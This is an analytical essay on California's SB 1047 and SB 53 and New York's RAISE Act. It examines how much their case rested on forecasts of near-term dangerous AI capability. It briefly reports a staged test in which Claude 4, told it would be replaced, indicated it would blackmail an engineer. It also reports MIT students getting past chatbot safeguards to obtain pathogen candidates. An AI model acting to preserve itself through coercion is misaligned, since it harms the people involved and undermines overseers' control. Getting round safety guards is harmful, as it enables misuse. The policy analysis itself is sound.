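# Expected Near-Term AI Capability as the Case for State Frontier-Model Laws: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

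## The three bills and what "near-term" means

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills aimed at catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause, or help someone else cause. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) followed in December 2025. Supporters argued for these bills partly by forecasting that the danger was near. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the AI company Anthropic as expecting the potential for serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". But supporters also gave reasons that would hold just as well if the danger were twenty years off. How much the case depended on the forecast matters because a law justified by a forecast gets harder to defend if the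 predicted date passes without incident.

### The bills

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Other states had mostly targeted the outputs of AI systems, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions, whereas SB 1047, as Kohler points out, focused mainly on how companies develop the models. Under the final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have to secure a "covered model" against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year.

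After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert group, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis given to legislators that September, calls it a "very light-touch approach". The bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on risky releases, leaving mostly disclosure requirements. The largest developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

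State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores wrote a New York bill that stayed closer to SB 1047. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June 2025, kept the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped it. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then changes it, which is called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these changes can be as small as technical adjustments, but this one rewrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed a text "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut. The New York State Senate text of the amendment uses California's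 definitions almost word for word, but adds a shorter reporting deadline and a new state office that large developers pay for.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Wiener | Wiener | Gounardes, Bores | Gounardes and Bores's bill, rewritten with Hochul |
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of frontier models that have spent over $100 million on training compute | As SB 53 |
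| Central duty | Reasonable care against critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports | Publish a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | As SB 53, plus a disclosure filing with the new office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | 30% of the model's training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $30 million | $3 million |
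| Outcome | Newsom's veto, September 2024 | Law since September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Hochul's signature on December 19, 2025, with changes agreed | Hochul's signature on March 27, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 |

In New York, a bill's sponsors are the legislators who carry it, while in California the legislator who carries a bill is its "author" and a "sponsor" is an outside group behind it. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

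### Frontier models, compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. That definition is too vague for a statute, so all three bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The threshold is 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the threshold. The threshold is a total, although the Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 1047's version as operations "per second".

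Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. The committee accepted it on the grounds that AI progress comes mostly from "scaling", or spending more resources on training, so frontier models are generally the ones trained with the most compute. It also conceded that training is getting more efficient and that a model capable of catastrophe may need less compute in future. A model can cross the threshold of 10^26 operations and be harmless, and lawmakers can adopt that threshold without any view on when a harmful model will appear.

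SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" for the kind of event they aimed to prevent. In SB 1047 it meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision in ways that would be a serious crime for a human. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. RAISE as passed set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

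SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", which is the chance of an event. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to come about in one of three ways:

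- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

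### Three expectations under one word

People in the field use "timelines" to mean expectations about how soon AI will reach a given level of capability. Speakers often don't say which level they mean, so at least three different expectations are treated as the same.

The most ambitious claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within years. AGI is an AI that equals or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The committee's SB 53 analysis said that "the finish line may not be far away". It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put AGI "a few thousand days" away and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei might expect it sooner. It added that some experts doubt AGI is imminent or even attainable.

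A narrower expectation is that one of the next models will have a particular dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. An early draft of SB 1047 was built on this idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described its key term, "hazardous capability", as a model's capacity to enable listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. A model could meet this definition without general intelligence. The Assembly committee recounts how researchers in 2022 changed an AI system built only to design drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Anthropic's "1-3 years" is also an expectation of this kind, since the company based it on its work with biodefense and cyber experts and made no claim in that passage about AGI.

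Another expectation is that progress will be fast, with no view about where it leads. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's general index of AI capability began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. A legislator can't tell from this whether next year's model will be able to help with a pathogen.

These expectations need not all come true together. AGI would probably bring the dangerous abilities, but a model could acquire one of them while remaining mediocre at most other things, and general scores could rise rapidly mainly because of gains in mathematics and coding. So a failed prediction about AGI is only weak evidence against a prediction about bioweapons. The claim at issue in the debate over the three bills, the near-term capability premise, is that models able to cause or enable a catastrophe are expected in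 the next model generation or within a few years. The expectation of specific dangerous abilities is almost the same claim. The AGI expectation supports the premise if AGI is expected within a few years, and the expectation of fast progress supports it only if that progress is also assumed to extend to dangerous abilities.

### Five kinds of reason

The text of the bills does not establish which reasons counted. A legislature states its grounds for a bill in a preamble called the findings. SB 1047's findings attribute the threat to "future development in artificial intelligence", without indicating how far in the future. SB 53's findings refer to "concern" that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities and to recent advances that could pose such a risk, also without a date. RAISE as passed had no findings. The forecasts appear alongside other arguments in committee analyses, letters,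 hearings and press statements about the bills. Nearly all of the arguments, including the forecasts, fall into five kinds. The examples are invented.

1. **A forecast that dangerous capability is close.** "The models due out next year could walk an amateur through making a nerve agent."
2. **Evidence that present models already show it.** "A chatbot anyone can buy today gave our testers a working attack on a water plant."
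3. **The lead-time argument.** "Nobody knows when this turns dangerous, but a new model takes months and a new law takes years."
4. **A political window that may close.** "Congress could forbid the states to act by spring, so we have to pass this now."
5. **Reasons with no date.** "These companies promised to test their models, and nobody can hold them to it." Competition that erodes safety and public ignorance of what firms know about their own products are reasons of the same kind.

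A quick way to classify a statement is to suppose everyone agrees the danger is twenty years away and check whether the argument still holds. A forecast of near-term danger would no longer support the law. A complaint about broken promises would still support having the law at some point, though perhaps less urgently. The argument about the political window would be unaffected because its deadline depends on Congress, not AI, even though "now or never" can sound like a forecast.

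The lead-time argument is harder to classify. The Assembly committee took the best statement of it from the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared" if capabilities leap. The argument doesn't require the leap to come soon, only that it could come before a legislature could react. The three bills give a rough measure of how long reacting takes. SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and the RAISE Act's start date is 21 months after its printing in March 2025. If lawmakers were sure that they had twenty years, a two-year delay would be no reason to hurry. The argument therefore depends on uncertainty about timelines, and someone confident in long ones can reject it.

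Using evidence about present models to argue that catastrophe is likely also requires a forecast. The committee described a class exercise at MIT in which students explored whether chatbots could help people without specialized training create pandemic-capable pathogens. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and obtained the names of four candidate pathogens. The committee also described a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, on learning that it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Both results concern models that existed at the time, but neither shows a model that could kill fifty people. The students made no pathogen, and the blackmail took place in a staged experiment. To argue from these results to a catastrophe, a speaker has to assume that later models will be more capable and will keep the same tendencies, which is a more modest forecast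 than a date for AGI.

Single passages also often mix kinds of reasons. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew on an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained of AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risk, a reason not tied to any date. The committee then said the bill would strengthen those obligations against harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which refers to future models but gives no timeframe.

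### Stated reasons and motives

A legislator's public argument for a bill may not be the reason for their vote. Supporters choose arguments to suit their audience, and a senator who privately expects AGI by 2030 may talk only about transparency because it offends nobody. Most members don't explain their votes at all. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and those 37 senators probably didn't all have the same reason.

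Accepting a reason also doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill. Newsom made the lead-time argument in the same message in which he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated objection to RAISE was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She addressed this by aligning the text with California's. Her objection explains much of the final law's shape, but it fits none of the five kinds.

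There can be several reasons for a bill to pass, each sufficient by itself. If distrust of the companies would have been enough to pass a bill, the forecast made no difference to the outcome, however often supporters repeated it. But a forecast that hardly anyone mentioned on the floor may be why a senator took up the subject. Counting quotations measures what supporters chose to emphasize. To judge what a bill needed to pass, one also has to look at who changed position, when, and which provisions had to be removed first.

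## SB 1047 as drafted, 2023 to June 2024

### An outline and a borrowed number

SB 1047 grew out of SB 294, an "intent bill" that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in September 2023. Legislators publish intent bills to gather comment, and these bills cannot move through the normal process until someone adds the full text. SB 294 ran to less than three pages, according to TIME. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, described what the finished law would do. Frontier companies would tell the state which safety risks they were testing for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capacities to a model. A reviewing body would assess these plans and conduct audits. Companies that failed to take precautions would be liable for the damage, and cloud providers would have to know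 who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. Disclosing a safety plan became one of many duties in SB 1047 and, in 2025, the core of SB 53.

SB 294 already included a declaration that the Legislature was concerned about catastrophic consequences from "future frontier AI models". Wiener's office argued that models would probably keep improving and might "suddenly develop new and surprising capabilities", because the compute used for the largest systems had doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade. The office also cited "early signs" that future language models could make biological and chemical weapons easier to misuse. It gave no dates or compute threshold, and Wiener told TIME that lawmakers would have to settle on a threshold.

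In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register 2023) required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which technical conditions would trigger reporting and to keep them up to date. Until then, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

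The 10^26 figure in Biden's executive order was a placeholder, and the section that sets it gives no derivation. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reports that Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on the order. The bill copied the 10^26 figure and the definition of a large computing cluster. It left out the order's second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, although biological weapons were among the first harms the bill listed. The 10^26 figure remained in use after Biden's order ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a later order rescinded Biden's on January 20, 2025.

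Senator Scott Wiener introduced the full bill in February 2024. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that "in the future" the most powerful models could pose serious dangers to public safety. A model at the bill's threshold would cost over $100 million to train and would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". Only one of the supporters the office quoted, John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, described the danger as near. He praised the bill for addressing "near-term potential risks". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of systems "beyond a certain level of capability", which could arrive at any time.

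### What the first version demanded

The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard on April 2, 2024 emphasized the period before training more than the final text did. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications by others. The developer had to certify the determination, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

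A developer that could not make the determination had to do the following:

- secure the model against theft and misuse, and build in a full shutdown;
- write a safety and security protocol, and follow federal guidance and industry best practice;
- refrain from training at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- test the trained model and try again to make the determination;
- if it still could not, release the model only with safeguards, and not at all if the risk was unreasonable;
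- certify compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer cannot test a model it has not trained, and called this a catch-22. The committee answered that the bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could rule out danger, and it expected that most could not do so before training. The precautions would therefore have applied to most covered models by default. That default makes sense only if a model just over the threshold has a real chance of being dangerous.

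### A forecast inside a definition

Wiener, as the bill's author, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee an explicit argument for why the threshold should be 10^26. It has five steps:

1. A model's average performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it.
2. Its performance on any single task also tends to rise, but less predictably.
3. The largest models so far used about 10^25 operations.
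4. Safety tests suggest that these models do not have hazardous capabilities, but they show warning signs that substantially larger models may.
5. Beyond 10^26 operations, therefore, it is prudent to test for hazardous capabilities before release.

A model's individual abilities, such as helping someone with a pathogen, are harder to predict than its average score, so developers cannot be sure what a model ten times larger than any before it will be able to do. If these abilities improved as smoothly as the average, developers could extrapolate a curve and know years ahead which model to worry about. Wiener concluded that without testing "it is impossible to rule out" hazardous capabilities in "the next generation of models".

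The only evidence about danger is in the fourth step, and Wiener did not describe the warning signs in his explanation. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, came closest to doing so by quoting METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR thought it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to replicate on their own or cause catastrophic harm. METR was describing the limits of its own confidence, not predicting that the next models would be dangerous.

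This is a weak form of the near-term capability premise, with "may" in place of "will", and the definition of a covered model depends on it. The first three steps do not imply any particular threshold. Someone who expected danger only at 10^29 operations could agree with everything Wiener said about scaling and still set the threshold a thousand times higher, while someone who thought GPT-4 was already dangerous would set it lower. The reasons for setting it just above the largest existing model are the claim that the warning signs concern the next generation and the convenience of a figure already in federal use.

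The threshold may have been meant to reassure critics as well as to anticipate more capable models. Because it was above every existing model, the bill covered no company's current product, and Wiener answered complaints about innovation by stressing that the duties fell on "a very small handful" of developers. The committee's analysis does not establish which purpose mattered more to him.

Wiener's reasoning also fits a moving threshold better than a fixed one. Each new generation of models is untested at first, but once several models of a given size have turned out harmless, that size no longer needs special care. The first version of the bill had a clause that tried to address a separate issue, the growing efficiency of training. It also covered any model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date fixed the level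 of ability, so a later model that reached 2024 performance with a tenth of the compute would still be covered.

Wiener agreed to delete "in 2024" from the clause covering models that perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The committee described the phrase as left in by mistake during earlier amendments. Without the date, the natural comparison is with a 10^26-operation model trained by current methods, so the required performance rises as methods improve and the clause covers far fewer models. The committee itself complained that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks.

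### How long a tenfold gap lasts

Wiener's compute threshold was ten times his estimate for the largest existing models. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in May 2024, put growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. At fivefold, it takes 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Counting from the April hearing, the first covered model would have arrived between September and December 2025.

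The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. "About 10^25" is a round number, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used 2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25. The threshold was five times the estimate for GPT-4 but only twice the estimate for Gemini Ultra. Growth estimates also varied. Wiener's office had used the 3.4-month doubling time in 2023. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the largest models.

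| Growth in training compute | Tenfold gap (from 10^25) | Fivefold gap (from GPT-4) | Twofold gap (from Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (Senator Scott Wiener's office) | 11 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Fivefold a year (Epoch AI) | 17 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Fourfold a year (Epoch AI) | 20 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| Doubling every 7 months (Scharre) | 23 months | 16 months | 7 months |

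OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. If Epoch AI's growth rates are applied to its estimates for those two models, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have appeared between March and June 2024, while the bill was still in the legislature. On these numbers, the threshold was twice the training compute of the largest existing model, and the phrase "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today" was an exaggeration.

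These estimates are imprecise. Using only data since February 2022, Epoch AI estimated 4.4-fold growth a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. At those rates, closing a tenfold gap could take between 11 months and almost six years. The interval for the trend since 2010 is much narrower, at 3.7 to 4.6, which gives 18 to 21 months.

So Wiener had good grounds for expecting covered models soon. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* quotes him telling a hearing in mid-2024 that such models "do not exist today but will exist in the near future". Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, called them "anticipated to emerge soon". Both statements are about model size. Whether a model of that size could help kill large numbers of people depends on the warning signs and can't be inferred from growth rates.

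### The Assembly committee's doubts

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and on June 18, 2024 it came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's staff strongly supported the bill and called its requirements "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry. They also acknowledged more openly than Wiener how little anyone knew. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and expected the harms to come from models not yet known to exist.

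They then considered whether the threshold of 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. Better training data and designs might one day make a model of 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. The European Union had already chosen 10^25 for a comparable rule. Or models of 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 existed. Those figures are consistent with fourfold yearly growth from Gemini Ultra, which leads to about 10^29 operations by mid-2029.

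The staff found a worse problem with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The bill held a model's original developer responsible for altered copies until someone fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that made the original a covered model. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A small amount of extra training, though nobody knew exactly how much, might undo a safe model's safeguards.

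The Assembly committee responded with a provision requiring the Frontier Model Division to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, resetting both the compute threshold and the fine-tuning threshold. The division would have to consider, among other things, how much compute had gone into any covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm. If it issued no regulations, the original thresholds would stay in force.

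The committee also removed the provision, by then called the "limited duty exemption", that let a developer exempt its own model. Its staff reasoned that the bill treated advanced models as "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that models at the threshold might be harmless. The two are consistent only if the threshold marks the point above which nobody yet knows what a model can do, and covered models must undergo a risk assessment for that reason.

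The 2027 date suggests that the committee expected to learn the answer fairly soon. By then several companies would probably have trained models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and regulators could look at what those models had done. Three years of growth at Epoch AI's rates would take the frontier from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 operations to between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27, or 30 to 60 times the threshold. The legislature would have had less need for yearly revisions if it had expected slow progress.

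Independent audits would have become compulsory only on January 1, 2028, more than two years after the first covered models would have arrived on Wiener's figures. That date is weak evidence about when anyone expected danger, and administrative delay explains it better. The state first had to create the Division, which then had to accredit auditors, and Wiener had admitted to TIME in 2023 that no state agency could implement such a law "tomorrow". The duties that needed no new institution, including risk assessments and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, did not have to wait for 2028.

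Apart from yearly adjustments for inflation, only the legislature, not the Division, could change the June text's other threshold, the $100 million training cost. The committee recognized that if computing became cheap enough, a model trained with 10^26 operations could be dangerous and still fall outside the law. Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability was falling about a thousandfold every five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, if a $100 million model proved dangerous, a competitor might train its equal a year later for about $25 million and have no duties under the bill.

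### "Too late" and "obsolete within a year"

Both committees relied on a passage from Scharre's report for the lead-time argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee introduced it by conceding that "the future is unclear" but insisting that the need to respond was evident. The Assembly committee reproduced the Senate's discussion, so its analysis does not add an independent judgement.

Scharre gave three reasons for writing rules in advance: AI progresses faster than policymaking, it is difficult to predict how well a new system will perform a specific task, and models spread quickly once built. He concluded that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". His point about prediction is the same as the second step of Wiener's argument for the threshold. His point about spread is a separate reason that a later law might not work, even if the legislature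 could pass it overnight, because too many people would already have the capability.

The committees quoted Scharre's conclusion without the projections behind it, which cover a longer period than "the next generation". He expected frontier models to use about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s, or about a million times if better algorithms are counted as extra compute. CNAS (2024) announced this under a headline about models "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030", which equates computing power with ability and omits the early 2030s. Scharre was advising policymakers to prepare for the next decade. His argument supports starting on a framework in 2024, but it gives no particular reason to expect danger from the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

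The trade associations replied that a compute threshold would "become obsolete within a year, requiring the law to change yet again". They added that size is a poor guide to risk, because a small model built for harm can be more dangerous than a large, benign one. The obsolescence objection depends on rapid progress. A threshold goes out of date either because ordinary models pass it or because smaller models match what large ones used to do, and both would mean that capability was advancing at least as fast as Wiener expected. It is a good objection to putting a number in a statute, but it does not show that dangerous capability was far away. The Assembly committee's yearly updates only partly met the objection, since they would not start until 2027.

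The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, denied the danger, calling the bill's scenarios imagined threats with "no basis in reality". The Senate committee answered that many leading researchers and AI executives had publicly warned of extinction. Their warnings show that serious people held the view, but are little evidence about timing, because the statement they signed gave no date. The coalition also wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its standards. This position reverses the lead-time argument by holding that rules written before the standards exist may be the wrong rules, and that waiting does little harm if the danger is distant.

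### Sorting the official case

Of the five kinds of reason, the **forecast** is clearest in Wiener's defense of the threshold, where he claimed only that nobody could rule the danger out. **Evidence that present models were dangerous** played little part. Wiener's office mentioned in 2023 that some models could write working cyberattack code, and that a paper had shown how to use them for a phishing scam against elected officials. Neither example is close in scale to mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and by 2024 Wiener was conceding that current models lacked hazardous capabilities.

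The case for the bill relied more on the **lead-time argument**. Besides the passage from Scharre, Wiener repeatedly compared AI with social media, which he said society had allowed to spread "without first evaluating the risks". The comparison depends on the belief that a technology becomes hard to regulate once everyone uses it. Lawmakers could draw on their own experience to judge that, without a forecast of catastrophe.

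Neither committee argued that California had a **political window**, a chance to act that would disappear. The closest argument came from Senator Scott Wiener's office, which complained that Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order "in doubt". That was a reason for California to fill the gap, but the office didn't claim that the chance to do so would pass.

The most common arguments for the bill did not depend on when dangerous capabilities would arrive. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and protect the weights of unreleased models. The Senate Judiciary Committee observed that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards. Economic Security California Action, the third co-sponsor, wrote that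 Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. The committee cited a *Washington Post* comparison between Meta, which aimed to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, and Stanford's language-processing group, which had 68. These concerns about market power lay behind the bill's rules on fair pricing and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, both of which could be justified without a catastrophe.

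The companies' promises to the White House are the strongest objection to the view that the bill rested on a forecast. Holding companies to those promises would justify a testing duty even if the danger were decades away, and the threshold of 10^26 operations would then be a convenient way to identify the largest developers. But holding companies to their promises would not justify the March version's default, which required a developer to take precautions against mass casualties before training any model it could not clear as safe.

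## The campaign over SB 1047 and the veto, July to September 2024

### Supporters on timing

In the spring of 2024 Senator Scott Wiener had cited warning signs in existing models without describing them. He described some on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener 2024), a reply to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, who had written to him against the bill. He told her that current models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". He relied on press reports of two experts' views. One, who had tested a model intensively, thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. The other, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener gave no test results from either expert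 and no estimate of how far "quite good" was from a working weapon, so Lofgren had to trust the experts' judgement or extrapolate the trend herself.

On August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had made a broader claim in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They told Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both chambers that they were worried about "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI" if companies developed it carelessly. They expected that generation within a year. They called the timing of the catastrophes "uncertain" but saw "a real possibility" that some could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

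Hardly anyone disputed the one-year prediction, which was about when companies would release more capable models. "Within years, rather than decades" could mean 2026 or 2033, and the professors claimed only that this was possible. They therefore supported the near-term capability premise in about the same weak form as Wiener had in April, when he argued that nobody could rule out the danger. They also made arguments that did not depend on a date, saying that companies had "massive incentives" not to take adequate precautions, that employees who reported dangers needed protection, and that AI systems that might cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops.

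Eight days later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the four, defended the bill in a *Fortune* op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, but he made no dated forecast. Bengio (2024) argued that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that a law would turn their voluntary promises into obligations. He also argued that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly, citing an open model that people were using to generate child pornography. The omission of a forecast is weak evidence of anything, because he was answering an earlier op-ed whose objections had nothing to do with timing, and he may also have thought the forecast would put off business readers.

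On September 9, with the bill on Newsom's desk, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their belief deserves some weight because many of them had seen unreleased models, but they offered no evidence from those models, and "may soon" is a weak claim.

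The retired general John Shanahan is harder to count as a forecaster. His February remark about "near-term" risks, which Payment Expert (2024) quoted again on August 22, gave no date, and he may have used the term only to distinguish weapons and cyberattacks from more speculative fears about machines taking over. By August 22, Wiener was citing Shanahan's support to answer OpenAI's concerns about national security.

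### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

Of these participants, only Anthropic quantified the danger, and it did so in August, after its first letter. In that letter, on July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that present systems were "in most cases" not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that the trend suggested "a strong likelihood that they will be in the near future". This forecast was firmer than the professors' "real possibility", yet the company declined to support the bill as it stood.

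Anthropic objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill required companies to write safety and security protocols that met certain standards, and let the state sue for large penalties over a breach that had harmed no one. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but AI safety had no settled best practices, so a state agency that set the details so early might get them wrong. Anthropic's own protocol was less than a year old, and the company had found "many ambiguities" when it first tried to apply the protocol to a product.

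The company proposed deterrence instead:

- Developers spending more than $100 million on a model would have to publish a protocol, but would decide its contents.
- Before any harm, the state would act mainly against companies that published no protocol, failed to follow it or misrepresented it. It could also act against an imminent catastrophe.
- If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

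Anthropic recommended this design partly because it did not require agreement about the danger. "Honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, and would pay only if they turned out to be wrong. But deterrence relies on fear of a penalty that comes after the deaths, and a company may be unable to pay for mass casualties. These weaknesses matter more the sooner the danger is expected.

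The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill in mid-August with amendments. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed.

| | Before August | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General enforces; an existing agency updates thresholds and sets rules for auditors; a nine-member board |
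| Safety protocol | Filed with the Division | Published with redactions; full copy available to the Attorney General |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalty |
| Main civil penalties | Possible without any harm | After death, injury, property damage or theft, or when public safety is in imminent danger |
| Court orders | Possible before any harm | Still possible before any harm |
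| Yearly outside audit | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The amended bill kept the duties that applied before any harm occurred, as Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) sets out, and moved the audits two years earlier. But it weakened the penalties for ignoring these duties, so a developer that skipped its tests and caused no harm would in most cases have faced a court order and no fine. Kohler notes that some supporters considered the result a watered-down compromise.

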